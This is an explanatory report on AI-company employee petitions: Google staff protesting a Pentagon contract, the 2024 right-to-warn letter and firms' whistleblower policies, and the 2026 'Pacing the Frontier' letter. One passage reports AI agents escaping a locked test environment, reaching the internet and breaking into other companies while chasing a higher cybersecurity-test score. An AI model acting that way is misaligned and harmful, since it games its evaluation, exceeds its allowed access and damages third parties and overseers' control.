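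According to a footnote in the letter, many of the signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world but left this out to improve their chances. Szilard had also weakened his text for tactical reasons in July 1945. Turner now regrets the omission, because he thinks the organisers gave up part of what they wanted before any negotiation began.

"We Will Not Be Divided" appeared at about the same time, signed by nearly 50 employees of OpenAI and 175 of Google. They believed that the Pentagon was telling each company that its rivals were about to give in, a strategy that they wrote "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). So they wanted staff and managers at each company to know that people at the other would also refuse.

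The plan failed when OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed that Friday, Fortune reported. By 4 March the letter had 957 signatures, according to Kim, a reporter for the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, but many of them probably came after the deal that the letter was meant to prevent. Employees can show what they think by signing such a letter, but only executives can promise that a company will refuse, and the executives of OpenAI and Google had made no such promise to each other.

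Anthropic sued, and around 9 March employees of rival companies filed a brief supporting it, acting in a personal capacity. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. Dean, one of Google's most senior people, also signed, siding against the Pentagon while Google was negotiating with it.

### Turner's attempt to stop the agreement

Turner's plan is unusual because he had little faith in petitions. He says Google had already ignored a large one about its work for immigration agencies. Petitions had also become a familiar form of protest at the company. In 2020, employees asked Pichai to stop selling to police forces, Fortune (2020) reported. Turner also thought Google would not care if a hundred engineers resigned. AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, and he guessed that one of them, Dean, could stop the deal by threatening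 to leave. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner reasoned that Dean had in effect already agreed to resign.

He preferred to rely on one person because a group is easier to break up. If several senior people threatened to leave, Pichai could offer some of them large bonuses to stay. The rest would then doubt that leaving would achieve anything.

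Turner spent vacation days writing a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. Under the proposal, Google would not let its AI select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, or turn bulk data into files on people not already under investigation. Missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis would remain allowed. A board of seven senior employees, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Management could overrule the board, but any such decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI staff. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda declaring the intended uses lawful.

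Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the board, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who said an answer would take months. When Turner asked again, explaining that the Pentagon's deadline was 8 July, he got no reply. Meanwhile senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. Google later said it had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, which relays a report by Business Insider.

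Turner warns that readers cannot check his account of private conversations, which he does not quote. Public reports do confirm the letter to Dean, the brief and the agreement. His inference that Dean never threatened to leave is weaker. He argues that such a threat would have won at least some binding limits in the contract. But the Pentagon had just refused binding limits from Anthropic, and Turner agrees that it would have refused his own proposal too. Dean could have made the threat and failed, and the contract would have been the same. Turner replies that Google could then have declined the contract.

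He also refused to talk to journalists throughout the campaign, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from inside and to be fair to people like Dean. Talking to the press had probably been the most effective tactic in 2018.

### The agreement and what followed

On Monday 27 April, organisers sent Pichai another letter and gave the text to the press. More than 600 employees had signed it, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents and staff from DeepMind and the cloud division, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). A third of the signers withheld their names. The February letter had asked for limits on use, but these signers wanted Google to refuse all classified work. They argued that classified networks are not connected to Google's own systems, so the company could not see how the military used its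 models or enforce any limit it had negotiated. They said they had a particular duty to speak because their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility", according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Turner signed too, although he thought refusing all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line.

News that Google had signed came that same week. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request. It says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against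 certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

Google told staff in an internal memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. A spokesperson said the company still shared the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also described providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms as a responsible way to support national security. The Pentagon argued that private companies should not dictate how it uses its tools in wartime. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not Google's managers. It is a weaker defence of "any lawful use" in areas such as bulk data analysis, where legislators have not yet written rules for AI.

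The protest continued after the signing, and the April letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, but the agreement remained in place. Turner left in June. When he published his account on 15 July, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security.

According to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Google announced on 5 August that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind, and news broke minutes later that Dean and several other researchers were leaving. Dean said he wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner, who had criticised him for staying, welcomed the departure but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon.

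Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had signed the April letter, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. Another reason she resigned was Project Nimbus, Google's contract with Israel. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the BBC had reported by 24 October that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

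### Testing the explanations

Other companies were ready to supply the Pentagon in 2026. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted similar terms before Google did, and on 1 May the department announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Emil Michael, a department official, called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic. But rivals were ready in 2018 too. The Maven letter mentioned Microsoft and Amazon, and other companies took over the work when Google left. Google could have pointed to rivals to justify staying in both years, so competition alone cannot explain much of the difference.

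Google faced more government pressure in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018 it risked, at worst, losing future Pentagon business by leaving Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Judge Lin later called the Pentagon's supply-chain label for Anthropic "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but Google could not have counted on that in February. Turner had warned senior managers in a memo that Google would give way because it held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases. The threat is documented, but its effect on Google's decision is an inference that Google has never confirmed.

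Fear seems to have been only part of Google's reason. Google had begun to rebuild its defence business in 2022 and dropped its pledge in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum. It also accepted terms that look weaker than those OpenAI had obtained from the same department. A company that signed only because it had to would presumably have asked for at least as much. The 2018 protest may have hurt Google's bargaining position. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and the brief that Dean signed added to their worry that the company might back out again. Google may have offered generous terms partly to reassure them, though no one involved has said so.

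Google could still refuse some military work. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records that mentioned an internal ethics review. An ethics reviewer can object to a drone swarm because it is plainly a weapon. But nobody at Google will know how a general-purpose model is used on a classified network, so nobody there can object to particular uses.

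Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven (not the Fortune reporter of the same surname), told Fortune that Google had learnt from the protest and made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She is the only named source for this, and Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Turner's experience only partly fits her account. He had to organise discreetly, but he found about 250 signers in a day or two through one discussion channel. Losing company-wide lists probably mattered more for reaching people outside DeepMind than inside it.

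**Secrecy** may have kept the number of signatures down in 2026, but the organisers still had the chance to object in time. Turner and an anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune both say that Google never told its staff about the agreement. Turner learnt of it late at night from a Signal group, and the researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal or even of the letter against it. Their accounts make the secrecy better documented than the closing of the lists. But Google had hidden Maven as well, and employees in 2018 wrote their letter only after the company had signed, whereas in 2026 they had two months' warning.

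**Layoffs and a weaker labour market.** This explanation is opinion. Laura Nolan said that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced technology workers' influence, and that they had never organised well because employers used to treat them so generously. The DeepMind researcher thought that automation was making protest harder. Neither gave evidence that these changes had made Google's managers feel freer to ignore staff. Fear of losing a job would help to explain why fewer people signed than in 2018, and Google's dismissals of employees who protested against Project Nimbus in 2024 must have added to that fear. It would not explain why managers ignored their most valuable employees, who were in a stronger position than ever. Pichai met Dean and his colleagues several times but failed to persuade them to stay.

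OpenAI's experience also suggests that employees had not lost their influence everywhere. Its deal with the Pentagon led to dissent among staff, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google's deal attracted less attention, even inside the company, and the DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was hoping people had moved on. As in 2018, an employer seems to have made concessions when staff and the public objected together, whereas Google's staff in 2026 objected mostly on their own.

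## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter ask for, and what did it get?

The signers of the 2024 letter asked AI companies for four commitments. By late 2026 the largest companies had promised a good part of the first three, though outsiders could check very little of it. The companies had promised almost nothing of the fourth. In May 2024 the news site Vox had exposed an example of what the signers wanted to stop, the agreements that OpenAI gave to departing staff.

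### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in share-like units. A passage from Vox's report, which Willison (2024) reproduced, put a departing employee's vested equity at probably millions of dollars. The agreements used that money as follows:

1. OpenAI gave the departing employee a general release, a document in which a person gives up legal claims against a company. It contained a non-disparagement clause.
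2. OpenAI told the employee that they had to sign in order to keep their vested units.
3. An employee who refused could lose all of the units.
4. An employee who signed could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Breaking these terms could also cost them the units.

Companies often pay departing staff extra to agree to stay silent. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already earned if they did not sign, which made refusing far more expensive. Signers also could not mention the agreement, so the public could not tell whether a quiet former employee had no complaints or had signed.

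Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and later signed the letter, refused to sign the exit agreement, so he was free to talk about it. He told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose it.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, in which he wrote that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it but should have. Vox then published documents with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, which would have been careless with a clause that affected hundreds of people.

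On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*, which quotes CNBC's report. OpenAI also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered only "a majority" of past employees.

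A contributor to *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspected that some prominent safety researchers had never received the message. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated, from a search for former staff, that more than 500 people might have signed, and only five of them had by then publicly reported being released. Those five reports show that OpenAI did release people. The others' silence is hard to interpret, because most people have no reason to announce their release and anyone still bound could not say so.

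### The signers' argument

By the time the letter appeared, twelve days after OpenAI's message, the company had already conceded much of the first principle. But the thirteen signers also argued that AI could do serious harm, up to human extinction, and that the companies building it had admitted as much. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* they wrote that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. They were probably thinking of OpenAI, whose non-profit board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days.

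The signers thought that current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, because the companies shared so little of what they knew. But confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies, which might be failing to address them, and ordinary whistleblower law was little help.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute. Its weakest step is from the companies' secrecy to a right to inform the public, since a well-informed regulator could serve much of the same purpose without public disclosure. The signers partly accepted this, because they claimed a special role for staff only as long as effective government oversight was missing.

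### What the four principles require

The first principle is broader than OpenAI's clause because it also bars companies from retaliating by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Staff at a private company can usually sell their equity only when the company arranges a sale, so a company can punish critics by excluding them from a sale, without cancelling any of their equity. CNBC reported later in June that OpenAI had dropped rules that treated former staff less favourably in such sales.

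Most hotlines require callers to trust the company to protect their identity. In the second principle, the signers requested a "verifiably" anonymous channel so that they would not have to rely on that trust.

The third principle concerns open criticism, and the fourth concerns publishing confidential information about risks. The signers accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

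This concession gives companies a reason to build good channels, since they could then expect to hear of problems before the newspapers did. But the signers did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. Leaving that to the employee gives the company little protection against someone who simply dislikes the company's answer, but if the company decides, the principle protects almost nobody.

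### Who signed

None of the four current OpenAI employees who signed gave a name.

| Employer listed by the signer | Current, named | Current, unnamed | Former, named | Former, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The five former OpenAI employees who gave their names were Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, also signed, as did Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. No one signed as a current employee of Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Two former OpenAI employees stayed anonymous even though OpenAI had just said it would not take away anyone's equity, so they either distrusted the promise or feared something else.

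Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the letter's three outside endorsers, could vouch that the risks were serious, but they could not confirm what the signers had seen at work. Their endorsements also leave open how much readers should trust the unnamed signers.

### The first replies

OpenAI told reporters that it already had a tipline for concerns and did not release new technology until suitable safeguards were in place, according to Dataconomy's *Another day, another AI warning that authorities won't care* (2024). A spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and promised to keep talking to governments and civil society. Google did not immediately comment. OpenAI did not commit to the four principles, and none of the five companies compared below appears to have adopted them as a set.

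Hilton gave OpenAI credit for dropping the non-disparagement terms. But he said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. An employee who keeps their equity can still be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Others read the letter as an attack on OpenAI. VentureBeat ran the headline *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, although the signers had accused no company by name. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman that summer to ask about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers, and told him the letter's signers had announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That statement is not in the letter. Kokotajlo had used those words about his own reasons for leaving.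 The mistake helped the signers get attention from Congress, but it turned a request to the whole industry into a dispute with one firm.

### What the companies have promised since

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. It scored each company's whistleblowing rules from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn from international standards with some additions about AI. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute gave 0 where it had no information, so a low score may mean only that a company had not published the information. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI. Russell is one of the seven experts who graded the companies overall, but the institute scored the whistleblowing items itself.

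**Non-disparagement and equity.** OpenAI told the institute that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses except where both sides have agreed not to criticise each other. It keeps confidentiality clauses that can limit public disclosure. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, without linking them to vested equity. It publicly renounced them in July 2024, after a review that a co-founder said had begun on 1 June, three days before the letter. Google scored 9 out of 10 on this item, but largely because of its own survey answers to the institute. Meta, the clear exception, obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000.

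**Anonymous channels.** OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the letter. That October it published the first version of its Raising Concerns Policy, which was three pages long (OpenAI, 2024). A 13-page version replaced it in January 2026. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, found that OpenAI had wholly or largely met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, counting partial fixes (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). A compliance team now coordinates reports, a process in which lawyers previously had a large role. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days.

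In its current policy, OpenAI (2026) says that it has no access to metadata that could identify an anonymous caller, and that staff can exchange messages with it without giving their names. This is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's score of 0 for OpenAI on anonymous two-way reporting. A fairer criticism is that nobody outside the company has confirmed its claim about the metadata. The institute gave all nine companies in its index 0 for independent certification of their systems, so none has shown that it meets the "verifiably" part of the second principle.

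OpenAI also handles safety concerns separately from misconduct. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making a safety decision with enough information, and may pass the matter to senior leaders or a committee of the board. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. An employee who thinks the right people made a bad decision may therefore be unable to take the concern further, and AIWI found no way to appeal.

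Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic lists two other channels, one for emergencies and one for general suggestions, but describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous. Tying protection to the company's own rules is a weakness because the company can change them. Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and weakened its commitment to pause development. An employee who objected to the new version would have had no breach to report.

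Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published whistleblowing policies for AI risks. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation, and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a confidential process for reporting AI dangers. xAI reported a non-public policy in the survey behind the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). xAI has also said that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

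**Open criticism.** OpenAI allows staff to report concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. It classes unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. Criticism that reveals nothing confidential seems to be safe under these rules, but much depends on what counts as confidential. OpenAI and the three researchers dismissed in October 2026 disagree about whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

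**Confidential information as a last resort.** Outside the European Union, OpenAI does not promise to protect people who go to the press after other routes have failed. For EU countries, it adds an appendix saying that the law may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. When the institute's survey asked about protection for disclosure to regulators, journalists and civil society, OpenAI answered "full". The accompanying note mentioned only government agencies, so the answer seems overstated. Google scored 10 on this point for a policy that the public cannot read, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 0.

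| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No gagging; no hold over vested pay | Promised; five releases on the public record by mid-2024 | Promised | Claimed in a survey | Absent; Meta enforces a clause against a former director | Absent |
| 2. Verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous line promised; anonymity unverified; no independent body | Anonymous line promised for breaches of its own safety policy; unverified | Channels exist; no two-way anonymity found | In development | Some channels claimed; nothing published |
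| 3. Freedom to criticise openly | Promised for reports to authorities; press leaks are misconduct | Protection promised for reports to outside safety bodies | Claimed in a survey | Claimed for reports to authorities | Claimed for imminent threats, to government agencies |
| 4. No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information as a last resort | Absent, except where EU law requires it | Absent | Claimed in a survey | Absent | Absent |

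Almost every entry describes what a company has promised. No company publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them, and the institute gave all nine companies a score of 0 for measuring whether their systems work. The number of reports alone would be weak evidence, since a company with none may have no problems or may have frightened its staff out of reporting. Figures on outcomes and on how companies later treated the people who reported would be more informative.

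It is hard to give the letter much credit for specific changes. Before it appeared, OpenAI had opened its hotline and released former staff from non-disparagement agreements, and Anthropic had begun its review. OpenAI published its policy after a further dispute in July 2024 over its agreements, and California later required large AI developers to provide an anonymous channel. The letter probably mattered more because it gave politicians and campaigners a list of demands. AIWI, founded the same year, has since pursued something close to the second principle.

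### What the signers did next

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that they said OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators and required staff to give up their right to whistleblower payments. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such disclosures. The whistleblowers did not give their names publicly, so it is not known whether any had signed the letter.

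In August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI in a letter for opposing SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company over its plan to end its non-profit parent's control. They argued that the plan would break a promise OpenAI had used to recruit staff. Four of the twelve, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright, had signed the right-to-warn letter by name.

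Later that month more than 30 people, including former OpenAI employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the non-profit, asking them to stop the restructuring. Hinton and Russell, two of the three endorsers from 2024, signed this letter too. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, and said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The former staff probably helped, but the attorneys general had the power to block the plan, and Musk was also suing over it. The 2024 letter had no addressee with comparable power over the companies.

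### Objections

In June 2024 OpenAI's hotline let staff report concerns anonymously, but only to the company, and the signers were worried about cases in which the company's leaders were the problem. Some of the letter's critics thought the hotline was enough, and an internal channel can fix a problem faster than a newspaper can. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI cites, advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others which found that people who had reported internally brought more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting was riskier, because most whistleblowers try their employer first, and those who went outside may have faced retaliation at the same rate.

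Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. To judge whether a model is safe, an outsider may need the company's most valuable knowledge, such as how it trains the model. OpenAI (2026) says that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and adds that its technology affects national security. A company could hardly keep any secret if each employee could decide alone that a risk justified publishing it. The signers explicitly protected trade secrets in the third principle, but in the fourth they asked only that people avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. The best answer is the independent body in the second principle, because experts bound to secrecy could examine the evidence without giving it to competitors. No company has set one up in the form the signers wanted, which weakens the companies' complaint that publication is too dangerous.

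Critics could also point out that the signers disclosed no specific danger. They described no model, test or incident, so readers who doubted that AI was dangerous learned nothing new about the technology. The signers could reply that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details, and that this was their complaint. That is a fair reply, and the letter gives good reasons for letting insiders speak, but neither shows that the details would have been alarming.

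Saunders gave one example in his Senate testimony. He said that for long periods at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The claim was concrete enough for OpenAI or an investigator to check, and outsiders could not have discovered the weaknesses themselves. He testified under his own name, after leaving the company, to a body that OpenAI's current policy says staff are always free to report to.

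## What changes when company leaders sign too, as in the July 2026 letter?

When a company's leaders sign a petition, their staff can sign it at little risk, and a government has more reason to read it. Critics also have more reason to suspect that the company stands to gain. The clearest example is *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. By December the US government had taken several steps on AI safety, but none of them gave the signers what they asked for, and other causes explain most of them better than the letter does.

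### What the signers requested

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world might then need to buy time. But every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone down together.

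They did not say what the tools would be. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some compared it to nuclear arms control.

The signers wanted the means to slow down but left open whether anyone should use them. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed although he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. He thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

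Some reporters missed the distinction between asking for a slowdown and asking for tools to slow AI if necessary. A CNN story opened with staff urging the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Notebookcheck used the headline "OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down", although its article explained that the tools were for use "if necessary". The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* more accurately described a call for "mechanisms to pace AI progress".

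### Who signed, and when

*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that the signers worked at nearly a dozen firms. Besides Amodei of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI, they included Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at a rival, Thinking Machines. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signers on the first day, and that number passed 1,300 within a week.

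A week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

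The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) calls this breach "almost certainly" the main catalyst for the letter. That is probably only partly right, because the letter is about automated research and does not mention escaped agents, and Anthropic had already called in June for a way to pause AI work worldwide. The breach better explains why so many people signed that week and so many reporters noticed.

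Anthropic publicly supported the letter the day it appeared. OpenAI said that AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society". Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist had signed. That day, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a statement arguing that giving everyone access to powerful AI was a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments.

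Sam Altman went further than OpenAI's statement. He told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, Axios reported. A later Axios article, *AI's manifesto war* (2026), attributes that help to OpenAI's researchers. If the first account is right, employees were partly signing their employer's own position.

### How the wording won signers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the letter masterfully worded. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* he identified the choices that he thought had widened its support:

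- The drafters asked for preparation, so people who thought it too early to slow down could still sign.
- They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown".
- They did not spell out the worst dangers, so nobody had to endorse a particular view of them.

He thought that the drafters could not have said more without losing signers. The signers' range of opinion supports him. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point when AI systems can build better AI systems to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". A colleague of his, who signed under the pen name roon, would press a magic button today to slow AI progress worldwide. But Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

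Szilard had also softened his text to win support in 1945, but gained only 11 signatures. The 2026 drafters won much more support, but weakened their wording considerably to get it. The thirteen signers of the 2024 letter had named human extinction as a possible outcome, whereas the 2026 signers wrote of a risk that development would outpace understanding and control. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, called the 2026 text decent by the standards of 2024 but far from candid.

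The letter also gives readers no way to check whether the government has complied. It sets no date, gives no threshold at which pacing should begin and includes no promise from any company. The AI Daily Brief pointed out that co-founders and chief scientists had the standing to propose a date, draft criteria or a coalition. It also said the letter would have been far stronger if the signers had stated openly that no effort without China could work. Because the request is so loose, almost any later meeting about AI could count as a partial success.

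### A petition the employer supports

In 1945 the Army stopped the petition at Oak Ridge, and in 2024 none of the four current OpenAI employees who signed gave a name. An Anthropic employee who signed in July 2026 was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, which does not take courage. Signing may have felt riskier at Google and Meta, which did not endorse the letter, and 267 people withheld their names on the first day. But most signers probably risked little, so their signatures show less about how worried they were.

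The 2026 letter was also easier for employers to support because of whom it addressed. Szilard petitioned the government that ran the program he worked on, and the 2018 and 2024 signers addressed companies. The 2026 signers asked a government that did not employ them to help restrain the companies that did. Google would have lost a contract by granting the 2018 request, but Anthropic and OpenAI could endorse the 2026 request in full without changing what they were doing.

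### What the leaders' names add

Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Before July, an OpenAI researcher might have privately wished for a slowdown but assumed that people at Anthropic or Meta would exploit it. Once the letter was published, employees of each company could see who had signed from the others.

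How much the leaders' signatures help depends on the companies' situation. Axios described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone is safer if all slow down, but each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do. In a true prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge doesn't help, because a company that expects its rivals to slow down still does better by racing. Only an enforceable agreement would work, which is a good argument for asking a government to enforce one.

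Common knowledge is more useful if each company wants to slow down with the others but fears doing it alone. Schulman seems to have had this milder case in mind, since he also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Either way, the signers could not bind their companies. Amodei could come close to making a promise for Anthropic, but he did not make one in this text.

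Seniority gives the warning more weight in one respect. Junior staff see only their own part of the work, whereas Pachocki and Kaplan oversee research on models that the public has not seen, so they are as well placed as anyone to judge how close AI is to automating AI research. The number of signers and the rivalry between their employers also make it hard to dismiss the letter as the view of one faction. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the agreement was striking in an industry with so many "bitter rivalries and disagreements".

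### The critics

The most common complaint was that the signers could stop the work themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for asking the government to stop work they were doing. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, made the same objection in September to an essay by Amodei. Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies* quotes him advising the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

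Sacks has a point about individual companies, which can stop for a while on their own. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. But a company cannot make its rivals or a foreign government stop. Vie McCoy, who supported the letter, saw it as a request for government to do what the companies could not do themselves, and on this narrower point the signers were right.

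Other critics suspected self-interest. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, called it outrageous that the two leading companies wanted the U.S. government to promote limits on the whole sector. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argued that government-backed pacing could make the few frontier companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

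This suspicion is reasonable but goes beyond the letter's text. The signers did not ask for licences or for limits on smaller firms, and a rule that slowed only the most advanced developers would help the firms behind them catch up. The leading firms would gain if the rules also held back everyone else, which the vague request does not rule out. Warning that their systems may soon do AI research by themselves is also good advertising, and by September Anthropic had drafted a prospectus for selling its shares to the public.

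Thierer also thought a global body would fail to constrain China and leave America more vulnerable. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if US companies paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort partly for this reason, but they did not explain why China would join.

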